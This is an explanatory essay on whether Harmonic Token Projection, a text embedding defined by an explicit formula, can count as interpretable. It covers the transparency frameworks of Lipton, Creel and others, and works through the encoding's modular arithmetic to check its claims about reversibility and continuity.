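# Can a text embedding defined by a formula count as interpretable? Analytic, learned and sparse dictionary representations compared

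## Text embeddings and the claim that a formula makes them interpretable

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or a whole document. The list has the same length whatever the text, often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, so a computer can compare any two texts by doing arithmetic on their lists. Mathematicians call the list a vector and each number a coordinate, or dimension. Search engines, recommendation systems and duplicate detectors use embeddings. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, describes the aim as placing texts with similar meanings close together and those with dissimilar meanings far apart, so that the distance between two texts can indicate how much their meanings differ.

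Most text embeddings are learned from large amounts of text, and nobody decides what their individual numbers mean. A few authors instead use an explicit formula to turn text into numbers, without fitting anything to data, and call the result interpretable. *Harmonic Token Projection (HTP)* (Schmitz, 2025), the clearest recent example, proposes such an encoding as a transparent alternative to learned embeddings. Whether a formula makes an embedding interpretable depends partly on the formula and partly on what people want from an interpretation.

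### From token vectors to a similarity score

Software first cuts a text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives each token its own vector. It then combines these into one vector for the whole text, a step known as pooling. The simplest way is to average them, coordinate by coordinate. If a two-token sentence has the token vectors (2, 6) and (4, 2), the average is (3, 4). A weighted average lets some tokens count for more. With a weight of 3 on the first token and 1 on the second, the result is (2.5, 5). Rare words usually get larger weights, because words like "the" and "of" appear in nearly every text and give little information about its topic. Baidya lists two other methods in use: keeping the vector of one special summary token, and keeping the largest value in each coordinate.

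Averaging discards word order. If every word has one fixed vector, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. Modern neural networks partly avoid this by computing each token's vector from the token and its neighbours, so "dog" can have a different vector in each sentence.

The usual score for how alike two texts are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. To compute it, multiply the matching coordinates, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths:

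cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96, and the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the score is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions score −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, score exactly 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates instead of two, but the calculation is the same with longer sums.

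A cosine of 0.96 means that two vectors point in almost the same direction, but what that implies about the texts depends entirely on how the vectors were produced. Baidya notes that a model trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question near its correct long-form answer, because the two share little wording.

### Comparing the scores with human judgement

Researchers test whether cosine scores track meaning by comparing them with people's ratings. The standard English test is the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), which Daniel Cer and colleagues assembled for a research competition in 2017. People rated each of its sentence pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (the same in meaning). The test portion has 1,379 pairs. Schmitz's software documentation illustrates the format with two invented examples. It gives "a man is eating food" and "a man eats something"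 a rating of 4.2, and it gives a pair about a plane taking off and a dog running a rating of 0.5.

Researchers usually summarize the comparison with the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose people rate four sentence pairs 4.2, 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and an embedding method gives the same pairs cosines of 0.81, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.55. The human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the method's ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

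Spearman correlation depends only on how the pairs are ranked. In the example, every cosine is above 0.5, even for the pair that people found unrelated, but this does not lower the method's score. The correlation is a single number for the whole list, so a value of 0.7 does not mean that a method is right about 70% of pairs, and two methods can have the same correlation while making errors on quite different sentences.

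### Where learned embeddings come from, and why people want to read them

The older learned embeddings are based on which words occur together. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec in 2013. It trains a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and adjusts the word vectors to improve the predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "lorry" and "truck", end up with similar vectors. GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, starts from a table of how often words occur near each other and fits vectors to those counts. BERT, from Jacob Devlin and colleagues, is a much larger network trained largely by filling in hidden words, and it computes a token's vector from the sentence around it. Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych created Sentence-BERT by training BERT further on pairs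 of sentences, so that the cosine between two pooled vectors would be a usable similarity score. Many later sentence encoders follow the same broad recipe with more data. In all of these embeddings, training determines the coordinates. Nobody chose what any given coordinate should represent, and it may not correspond to anything that has a name.

This becomes a problem when somebody has to explain a result. A search system ranks one document above another because its cosine is higher, but the higher cosine might come from a shared topic, a close paraphrase or just a few words in common, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A lawyer searching past cases may need to know why the system left one out. A hospital that uses embeddings to find similar patient records would want to know whether a match rests on the diagnosis or on the doctor's phrasing. Someone auditing a recruitment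 tool may need to know whether the vectors for applicants' CVs carry information about sex or ethnicity, and whether the ranking uses it. Some of these users need a reason for a single score, while others need to know what information a vector holds.

### Harmonic Token Projection

Tcharlies Schmitz works in data science at PX.Center, a Brazilian freight brokerage platform. His preprint, which he wrote alone, is dated 28 October 2025 and appeared online that November. The method treats the characters of a word as one very large whole number, divides that number by a series of fixed divisors, and records each remainder as a point on a circle. The coordinates of those points make up the word's vector.

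Schmitz has since returned to the method with two co-authors, Débora de Faria Ferreira Gomes, also of PX.Center, and Talia Correia Schulz of the Federal University of Paraná. Their short conference paper, *Harmonic Token Projection (HTP)*, restates the encoding and credits the preprint with introducing it. A separate abstract by the three, *Application of Harmonic Token Projection (HTP) on STS data sentences*, reports the STS-B test. They measured HTP's scores themselves and took the figures for word2vec, GloVe, BERT and Sentence-BERT from other publications and leaderboards.

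Schmitz, Gomes and Schulz, in *Analytical Integration of Harmonic Token Projection (HTP) with FAISS*, describe using HTP to match drivers with freight. They encode attributes of a freight request, such as vehicle type, cargo and location, then use FAISS, a software library for searching large collections of vectors, to find the 1,000 most similar records of drivers with past contracts. They then filter these by geographic distance. They give no accuracy figures. Some of the method's appeal here is that a company can turn a vector back into the exact label, since much of the text in such a system consists of category labels, such as "Truck" or a type of cargo.

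*Modular Linear Tokenization*, by Schulz, Schmitz and Gomes of the same group, makes a narrower claim about a related encoding. The encoding turns a category's identification number into a short vector by arithmetic on remainders, and the number can again be recovered exactly. They accept that a predictive system may need trainable layers on top to capture how categories relate in meaning, and they present the encoding as a base for learned embeddings instead of a rival to them. Schmitz makes a stronger claim for Harmonic Token Projection, that similarity of meaning already shows up in the formula's output.

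Anyone can check at least part of this with the author's Python package, version 0.1.0, which is available under an open licence from PyPI's *Harmonic Token Projection (HTP)* page. As of October 2026, nobody outside the group appears to have published a replication, so the evidence for the method's benchmark performance still comes from its developers.

### The argument in four premises

Schmitz does not set out his case for interpretability as a numbered argument, but the pieces are all in the preprint, and they fit together like this:

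1. Every step from text to vector is an explicit formula.
2. Each coordinate of the vector has a defined mathematical meaning.
3. Anyone with the vector can recover the original text.
4. Similarity scores between the vectors track human judgement.

Therefore, the embedding is interpretable.

In the premise about explicit formulas, Schmitz contrasts his encoding with trained networks, whose parameters he calls opaque. His encoding has no trained parameters and no randomness, so the same word always has the same vector. A reader can work out why a coordinate has the value 0.5 from the spelling of the word. Pooling also follows an explicit rule. In one version, Schmitz weights each token by a formula that gives rarer tokens more influence, and in another he drops common function words and takes a plain average. The weighted version does need token counts from some body of text, but the PyPI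 page describes this as collecting frequencies, not training parameters.

Schmitz lists interpretability as one of his encoder's five properties and justifies this by the meaning of the coordinates. Each coordinate is the sine or cosine of an angle computed from the remainder when the word's number is divided by a known divisor. Gomes and colleagues say that every coordinate has a "defined analytic meaning". Coordinate 217 of a word2vec vector, by contrast, has no such known meaning. If interpreting a representation means being able to say what each of its parts is, defining the coordinates by a formula seems to be a direct way to make an embedding interpretable.

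Anyone with a word's vector can also recover the exact word, rather than guess it from nearby vectors, because a large enough set of remainders determines the original number, and that number determines the characters. Schmitz connects this with uses that need to trace an output exactly back to its input, including explainable AI and reversible database indexing.

The claim about human judgement is supposed to make Harmonic Token Projection more than a storage format. The other three claims also hold for an ordinary computer file, which stores text by explicit rules, with a defined meaning for every number and perfect recovery, yet nobody would offer its raw bytes as an account of what a sentence means. The reported Spearman correlation between the method's cosine similarities and people's ratings is roughly 0.7 on English STS-B. Schmitz takes this as a sign that the numerical structure of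 written symbols carries some of the structure of meaning. He acknowledges that a word like "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to money or to a river, and that averaging may weaken the meaning of longer texts.

The argument is most persuasive as a comparison. According to Schmitz, learned embeddings give useful similarity scores but little else that a person can inspect, while his formula gives scores in the same range as some of them, along with a known procedure, defined coordinates and exact recovery. If that is right, a user who switches gives up some accuracy against the best encoders and gains an embedding that can be fully inspected. To conclude that the embedding is interpretable, Schmitz also has to assume that people can interpret an embedding with these four properties, which he leaves mostly unstated in the preprint. He comes closest to defining "interpretable" when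 he says that the meaning of the coordinates makes the embedding "mathematically transparent and analyzable".

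## What it means for an embedding to be transparent or interpretable

Most people would call Schmitz's method transparent because its formulas fit on a page, but machine learning researchers use "transparent" for several properties, and an encoding can have one without the others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, so he distinguished three kinds of transparency. Researchers still use his division. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, uses it to classify the models it compares.

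### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton originally used algorithmic transparency to describe the procedure that trains a model. His example is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians can prove that training such a model will reach a single solution, even for data nobody has seen yet, but they have no comparable proof for deep neural networks. This definition hardly applies to Schmitz's Harmonic Token Projection, which involves no training. Later work broadened the term to include how a model turns an input into an output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) requires only that a user can inspect the procedure by mathematical analysis, and gives the example of a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies its label. Harmonic Token Projection easily meets this broader definition, since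 a reader can follow every operation between the characters of a word and the finished vector.

Decomposability means that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. A branch in a decision tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton also requires the inputs themselves to be individually interpretable. A linear model can be decomposable if its inputs are age and blood pressure, but not if they are 300 anonymous quantities. This condition matters greatly for embeddings because their coordinates usually become the inputs to a cosine, a classifier or a ranking, none of which is decomposable unless somebody can explain what the coordinates represent. Lipton doesn't treat decomposability as a guarantee of understanding. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk, for instance, can be positive or negative depending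 on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its input and parameters in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that a very deep decision tree may fail this test while a compact neural network passes. He also notes that the size of a model does not always determine the work needed for one prediction. Harmonic Token Projection has a tiny formula, and a patient person could compute one coordinate of one word by long division. Doing this for all 512 coordinates of every word in two sentences is unrealistic without a computer, and a person with a computer could also run BERT.

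Researchers can measure simulatability instead of assuming it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. Schmitz reports no test of this kind.

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but the reverse does not hold. Lipton gives the example of a linear model on heavily engineered inputs, which is algorithmically transparent but not decomposable. The same could easily be true of an embedding computed by formula.

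### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency differently, by how closely someone looks at a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists who compared two standard software packages on the same mathematical model found coding errors that their field had missed despite knowing the mathematics. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data, which nobody could detect by reading the algorithm or the code.

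Harmonic Token Projection does well on all three, since its formula and code are public and nothing in it is random. Run transparency still takes some care. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows "é" to be stored either as one character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent mark. The two look identical on screen, but Schmitz's formula as printed turns them into different numbers, and so different vectors, unless the software first converts them to a common form. Reproducing a sentence vector years later would require the exact input, the software version and, for weighted pooling, the same token counts.

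Creel's distinctions all concern the computation. A programmer could have every kind of transparency she describes and still not know what coordinate 40 measures about a text.

### Four things a person might want to understand

People who ask for an interpretable embedding may want to understand how the vector is produced, what a single coordinate means, why two texts get a particular similarity score, or why a decision based on the vector was made. Evidence about one often doesn't help with another. Suppose a law firm's search tool shows the 20 most similar past cases and leaves out a tenancy dispute that a lawyer thinks is relevant.

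An engineer at the firm needs the specification, the code and a record of the run to understand the procedure, and can check them by recomputing the vector. The relevant standard is faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an interpretation reflects a model's true reasoning process. The paper contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, or how convincing people find the interpretation. A formula that produces the vector is automatically a faithful account of how the vector was computed.

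This advantage is central to Rudin's (2018) case, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, for models that are interpretable from the start. If someone explains an opaque model by fitting a simpler one to its predictions, the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, or it could replace the original. It can also match the original's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. A second model that uses race could reproduce most of its predictions, because race is correlated with both in the data. A judge who read the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first used race.

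Rudin, however, asks for more than faithfulness. She thinks interpretability depends on the field and cannot have an all-purpose definition, but that an interpretable model is usually constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the domain. For example, a medical model might be constrained so that risk never falls as a certain symptom gets worse. Number theory constrains Schmitz's formula, but nothing in the formula corresponds to a known fact about language, such as that "not" reverses a claim.

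Evidence that a single coordinate is interpretable has to involve people at some point. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". In Doshi-Velez and Kim's strongest test, real users do a real task. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output for a new input, or working out what change to the input would produce a different output. The least demanding test measures a formal property that stands in for interpretability, and they consider it most appropriate when earlier tests with people have already validated that kind of model.

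Somebody could read a coordinate's description and guess whether its value will be high or low for a new sentence. They could also start from a high value and try to say something true about the sentence. Schmitz's definition of each coordinate is a formal property, and nobody has yet shown that people can use such coordinates.

Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept user performance as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the system's reasoning. An embedding therefore needs separate evidence of faithfulness and usefulness. Schmitz can show faithfulness directly from his formula, but he still has to show that the description is useful to somebody. Jacovi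 and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", and they cite attention, a mechanism that weights the words in a text, which researchers had considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that similarity scores need their own explanation methods, because the importance of a word in one text depends on what the other text contains. Cosine similarity can always be split exactly by coordinate, whether or not the embedding is learned. In the earlier example of (3, 4) and (4, 3), each coordinate contributes 0.48 to the score of 0.96. This split only helps the lawyer if she knows what the coordinates stand for. A breakdown by pairs of words, such as "tenant" in one case and "lessee" in the other, would help her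 more, and some of the methods that Opitz and colleagues review produce contributions of this kind that add up exactly to the score. To check whether such a breakdown is faithful, somebody can delete the words it marks as important and see whether the score changes as predicted.

People can sometimes interpret a similarity score without being able to interpret any single coordinate. S3BERT, a method in the same review, divides the vector into blocks and trains each block to track one aspect of meaning, such as negation or number, but the individual coordinates within a block have no meaning on their own. It gives "two men are singing" and "three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, and a user can see that the shared concepts raised the score while the different numbers of men lowered it.

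The tenancy case did not appear because it ranked below 20 others, so explaining its absence involves the cut-off and the competing cases as well as its own vector. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and social science to argue that answers to why-questions should be contrastive, selective and socially interactive. The lawyer wants to know the main reason this case ranked below that one, not all 512 products, and she may want to argue back. The evidence would have to include the other candidates, any filters, and what would have put the case on the list. In the freight system that Schmitz et al. describe, a driver might miss out on a load because of the geographic filter, and then no account of the embedding would explain it.

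### Two explicit encodings with nothing to read

An explicit formula is not enough to make an embedding interpretable, as a cryptographic hash shows. A hash is a fixed public procedure that scrambles any input into a string of bits, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which can be read as 32 whole numbers between 0 and 255 and used as a word's vector. The same word always has the same vector, every step is published, and no data has been fitted. But changing one letter changes about half of the bits, so the vectors for "lorry" and "lorries" are no more alike than those for "lorry" and "treaty". The cosine between the vectors for any two different words is typically near 0.75, because none of the numbers is negative. Someone could identify a word by hashing every entry in a dictionary until one matched, but that uses the whole vector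 as a label. A reader can't learn anything about the word's spelling, topic or grammar from coordinate 5 alone.

SHA-256 is designed to be hard to follow, but an embedding that is easy to follow can also have uninformative dimensions. A published table could assign each of 50,000 words a row of 300 random numbers. Encoding a word would only require looking up its row, so the table easily passes the version of simulatability that counts the work for one prediction, though its 15 million entries are far too many to hold in mind. Yet the numbers in column 12, for example, have nothing to do with the words. If a table doesn't count as a formula, a few lines of code can generate every entry from a published random-number generator and a fixed starting value, and column 12 is just as uninformative.

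Trained neural networks are a real example of the same point. Once training ends, BERT's weights are fixed, and the network is an explicit (if very long) formula. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the paradox of their field, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside neural networks. Researchers have the weights and the architecture, can compute the output for any input and can alter any part of the network, yet they don't understand how it works. If an explicit formula were sufficient for interpretability, BERT's vectors would already be interpretable, and Schmitz would have no contrast to draw.

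He could reply that his formula is short and has no fitted values, while even the smaller standard version of BERT has about 110 million. This is fair, but it shifts the argument from explicitness to simplicity, and the random-number generator is simple too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, saying that people understand a set of observations when they can use its regularities to describe it more briefly. Purely random data, such as the dice table, has no regularities to use. The generated table does compress into a few lines of code, but this doesn't make it more meaningful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file doesn't necessarily give more understanding than the original.

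So the premise about explicit formulas does not establish the conclusion by itself. Schmitz offers three other premises, and these examples don't rule out that his coordinates are more readable than a hash. But if they are, the reason must be what his particular formula computes. Having a definition is not enough, because "the fifth number in the SHA-256 output" is also an exact definition.

### What an explanation has to do

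Several recent works treat what counts as an explanation as a partly philosophical question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers need to keep working with philosophers to clarify their concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question, and they distinguish two ways it can match a model. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model, while explanatory faithfulness requires its steps to match those inside the model.

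The distinction comes from work on neural networks, but it also applies to text embeddings, and Harmonic Token Projection does well on it because the published formula matches the computation step by step. The formula does not explain why the resulting scores agree with human ratings as often as they do. It is the same for the sentence pairs that the method ranks well and those it ranks badly, so an explanation must also involve the sentences and the people who rated them.

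A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), asks how to choose between rival explanations. The problem is not hypothetical: two research teams analysed models on the same algorithmic task and came up with mechanisms that contradict each other, although both accounts looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to make testable predictions, and among their most important virtues are fruitfulness (success on data that the explanation's author had not seen) and being hard to vary. They define the latter by a score,

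hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true, and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score.

Someone might notice that column 12 of the random table has high values for "river", "boat" and "rain", and call it the water column. They then find that "harbour" has a low value and change the label to "moving water", and after checking "waterfall" they change it again. Each new label fits the words checked so far but doesn't help predict the value of the next word. A label for a meaningful coordinate would keep working on new words, so testing it on them is a practical way to tell a real interpretation from one fitted to a few examples.

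*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes judging a representation by what stays constant in it and by which questions about interventions it can support. This standard doesn't require coordinates to have names. For an embedding, a user might ask how the vector changes when "guilty" becomes "not guilty". Anyone can find out by encoding both versions, whether with a formula or a trained network. The more demanding test is whether the edit has a similar effect across many sentences, so that a person can predict its effect on the next one.

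### The defender's reply

A defender of the formula can point out, with good support, that whether it "tells a reader nothing" depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the right kind of explanation to vary with the user's expertise and the time available. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports an argument by Zhou and Danks that interpretability is relative to a specific audience, such as engineers, users or the people a system affects, rather than intrinsic to a model. *GFGE* (2026) likewise treats explanations as shaped by the recipient's beliefs and background knowledge, and notes that the recipient may understand an explanation differently from how the analyst meant it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "transparency" sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the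 humans trying to understand it. Creel adds that a single kind of transparency can be enough for a particular goal.

A known formula serves some goals very well. An engineer who needs two offices to produce the same vectors doesn't have to send a large model file or worry that a supplier will retrain the model. An auditor can reimplement the formula, encode a thousand words and check that the company's software gives the same results. She can also rule out some problems in advance, such as the stereotypes that a learned vector for "nurse" may carry from its training text, because a vector that depends only on the word's letters can't pick them up. For these purposes, it seems reasonable to call the encoding transparent. The hash and the random table aren't counterexamples to this use of the word, because both are also reproducible and easy to audit.

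This reply covers only the procedure, not the coordinates, the similarity score or the decision. The auditor can confirm every value in column 12 of the random table without learning what any of them indicates. If she recomputes a cosine of 0.96 between two cases, she confirms that the software calculated it correctly, but the lawyer still doesn't know whether the cases share a legal issue or only some standard wording.

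If interpretability is relative to a purpose, anyone who claims it must also name the purpose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* partly supports judging explanations by their practical use, but warns that without discipline this becomes an excuse for vagueness, because researchers can claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions. Lipton had already asked that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. Schmitz's claim is well supported if it means that an engineer can reproduce and check every vector. But he also has explainable AI in mind, where the person asking for an explanation will often be someone like the lawyer.

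## How Harmonic Token Projection turns a word into a vector and back

Whether Schmitz's coordinates have a meaning that a reader can use depends on what his formula computes. The formula uses only whole-number division and a little trigonometry. Schmitz gives no worked example, so the illustration below uses words of at most three letters and the divisors 7, 11 and 13, which keep the numbers small enough to check by hand.

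### From letters to one large number

In Unicode, "c" is 99, "a" is 97 and "t" is 116. Schmitz lists these numbers in order and adds zeros at the end until the list reaches a fixed length, L_max. If L_max is 3, "cat" becomes (99, 97, 116) and "at" becomes (97, 116, 0). He then reads the list as the digits of a single number in base 65,536, much as people read 4, 0, 7 as 4 × 100 + 0 × 10 + 7:

N = u₁B^(L−1) + u₂B^(L−2) + … + u_L, where B = 65,536 and L = L_max

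For "cat", this is 99 × 65,536² + 97 × 65,536 + 116 = 425,208,119,412. The number for "car" is 2 lower, because "r" is 114.

The zeros at the end turn short words into large numbers. With L_max = 4, "cat" becomes (99, 97, 116, 0), and its N is 65,536 times larger than without the zero. The same word therefore has a different N, and usually a different vector, for each choice of L_max.

Base 65,536 is large enough for most characters in everyday use, but many emoji have Unicode numbers above it. In the formula as printed, the excess carries into the preceding digit. For example, the letter "a" followed by the grinning-face emoji (128,512) has the same N as "b" followed by character 62,976, so both strings get the same vector. Schmitz's Python package is documented as handling any Unicode string, so the software may treat such characters differently from the printed formula.

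### From the number to points on circles

The next step divides N by each number in a fixed list, the moduli, and keeps only the remainders:

rᵢ = N mod mᵢ

The moduli have to be pairwise coprime, which means that no two of them share a factor above 1. With 7, 11 and 13, the three example words give:

| Word | N | N mod 7 | N mod 11 | N mod 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 425,208,119,412 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
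| car | 425,208,119,410 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| dog | 429,504,004,199 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A reader can check this without dividing twelve-digit numbers. When divided by 7, the base 65,536 leaves a remainder of 2 and its square leaves 4, while the codes for "c", "a" and "t" leave 1, 6 and 4. So N leaves a remainder of 6, the same as 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 + 4 = 20 does.

Schmitz then places each remainder on a circle. A circle for modulus 7 is like a clock face with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6 from the top, and the two coordinates give the horizontal and vertical position of the hour:

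Eᵢ = (sin(2πrᵢ/mᵢ), cos(2πrᵢ/mᵢ))

"Cat" is at hour 6 of the seven-hour clock, which gives (−0.78, 0.62). The other two clocks give (−0.54, 0.84) and (−0.82, 0.57). Joining the pairs produces the word's vector, (−0.78, 0.62, −0.54, 0.84, −0.82, 0.57). In general, k moduli produce 2k coordinates, so a 512-coordinate vector uses 256 moduli.

Confusingly, the introduction to Schmitz's preprint gives another formula, with no remainders in it:

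E(t) = [sin((N + φ)xᵢ), cos((N + φ)xᵢ)]

He doesn't define φ or xᵢ. If φ is 0 and each xᵢ is 2π/mᵢ, the two formulas agree because sine and cosine repeat after every full turn. With other values, the formulas give different vectors and the decoding method below doesn't apply. Even when they agree, the version with remainders is safer on a computer because it reduces N with exact integer arithmetic before any rounding. A 64-bit floating-point number can't store most integers of N's size exactly once words are more than a few letters long.

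### Getting the word back

To decode a vector, the software first turns each pair (s, c) back into a remainder. The function atan2 takes a sine and a cosine and returns the angle, which the software rescales and rounds to the nearest hour:

r = round(m × atan2(s, c) / 2π) mod m

The pair (−0.78, 0.62) has an angle of about −0.90 radians, which is one seventh of a turn backwards from the top. That is −1 on a seven-hour clock, and one hour back from 0 is 6.

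The remainders then have to be combined into N. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about 1,700 years old, guarantees that remainders for pairwise coprime moduli fit exactly one whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the product M of all the moduli. The formula for that number is

N = (r₁M₁y₁ + r₂M₂y₂ + … + r_kM_ky_k) mod M

where Mᵢ is M divided by mᵢ, and yᵢ is chosen so that Mᵢyᵢ leaves remainder 1 on division by mᵢ. Because Mᵢ is a multiple of every other modulus, each term sets one remainder and leaves the rest alone.

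Take the single letter "c" with L_max = 1, so that N is just 99. Its remainders are 1, 0 and 8. The product M is 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, and the formula gives

1 × 143 × 5 + 0 × 91 × 4 + 8 × 77 × 12 = 715 + 0 + 7,392 = 8,107

Subtracting 8 × 1,001 leaves 99, which is "c" again.

Schmitz writes that small numerical deviations in the coordinates cause negligible reconstruction errors, of about 0.001. This can't be true of the recovered number, which is always whole. Rounding removes a small deviation, but a deviation large enough to change a remainder by 1 produces a very different number. If the software read the last remainder of "c" as 9 instead of 8, it would recover 22, an unprintable control character, instead of 99.

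### How large the moduli have to be

The same three moduli fail on "cat" because its N is over 425 billion, and the theorem only identifies numbers below 1,001. The remainders, 6, 10 and 11, decode to 76, which as a list of three characters is two zeros followed by "L".

Schmitz does say that recovery works for whole numbers from 0 up to M, but he doesn't work out what this requires for words. It follows from his equations. A list of L_max characters can produce any N from 0 to 65,536^L_max − 1, so recovering every possible list requires

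M ≥ 65,536^L_max = 2^(16 × L_max)

Raising L_max by one character adds 16 bits to the required size of M. The length of the word itself makes no difference, because the zeros added to the end of short words put them in the same range as long ones. Schmitz's earlier preprint on encoding identification numbers, *Modular Linear Tokenization (MLT)* (2025), does state a condition of this kind, namely that the number of available codes must exceed the number of categories.

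Neither the preprint nor the later conference paper from Schmitz's group gives the moduli or L_max for Harmonic Token Projection, so nobody can recompute the published vectors from either paper alone. By default, the Python package sets L_max to 32 and, for a vector of D coordinates, uses the first D/2 primes as moduli. According to its documentation, 512 coordinates are enough to recover any word of up to 143 characters. The remaining figures below come from multiplying the primes and applying the condition above.

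| Coordinates | Moduli under the package's default rule | Largest L_max with guaranteed recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 3 | none |
| 16 | first 8 primes | 1 |
| 32 | first 16 primes | 4 |
| 64 | first 32 primes | 10 |
| 128 | first 64 primes | 26 |
| 256 | first 128 primes | 61 |
| 512 | first 256 primes | 143 |

With the default L_max of 32, guaranteed recovery needs the first 76 primes, or 152 coordinates. Schmitz tested vectors of 4 to 1,024 coordinates on STS-B and concluded that the method keeps "full reversibility" as it scales. If he used the package's moduli and an L_max of 32, that conclusion is false for every size he tested up to 128 coordinates.

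He could have used larger moduli for the short vectors, but rounding limits how large they can be. A 4-coordinate vector has room for only two moduli. If L_max is 16, enough for most English words, M needs 256 bits, so each modulus needs about 128. Neighbouring remainders would then be about 2 × 10⁻³⁸ radians apart on the circle, while a 64-bit floating-point number is accurate to only about 16 significant digits, so vast numbers of different remainders would be stored as the same coordinates. Schmitz and colleagues describe the encoding as free from "floating-point drift", the gradual build-up of rounding errors, but for vectors this short, ordinary rounding would destroy the information at the first step.

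With 512 coordinates, the largest modulus is 1,619, so the angles for neighbouring remainders are at least about 0.004 radians apart, which a computer can easily distinguish. For an L_max of 32, any 76 of the 256 remainders determine N, so the vector has 180 more pairs than it needs. *FontCode* (2017), which describes how to hide information in text by slightly altering the shapes of letters, uses spare remainders like these to correct errors. By its formula, 180 spare remainders could correct up to 90 wrong ones, though Schmitz's decoder doesn't attempt this.

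### Small changes in N and small changes in a word

Schmitz lists continuity as a property of the encoder, meaning that small changes in N move the points smoothly around their circles. Adding 1 to N moves a point by 360/m degrees, where m is the circle's modulus. That is about 51 degrees for modulus 7 and 0.22 degrees for modulus 1,619. So the claim is true when the change in N is small compared with the modulus.

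Most changes to a word change N by a large amount, though. "Cat" and "car" differ by 2 only because the changed letter is in the last place of the list. Changing "cat" to "bat" lowers N by more than four billion and changes the remainders from (6, 10, 11) to (2, 6, 2). With the package's L_max of 32, even "cat" and "car" differ by 2 × 65,536²⁹. Closeness doesn't reflect meaning either. With L_max = 3, the nearest neighbours of "cat" are "cas" and "cau".

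In *Primal*, Khasia (2025) studies a related encoding that multiplies its inputs by square roots of prime numbers before taking sines and cosines. At a low frequency setting, nearby inputs stay close together and the original values can be recovered almost perfectly. At a high setting, which Khasia recommends for one-way hashing, the angles wrap around the circle many times, nearby inputs scatter, and recovery fails. In the worked example of Schmitz's encoding, N for "cat" goes around the seven-hour clock about 60 billion times. That encoding can still be reversed because it keeps exact remainders for suitable moduli, but I see no reason to expect similar spellings to have similar vectors.

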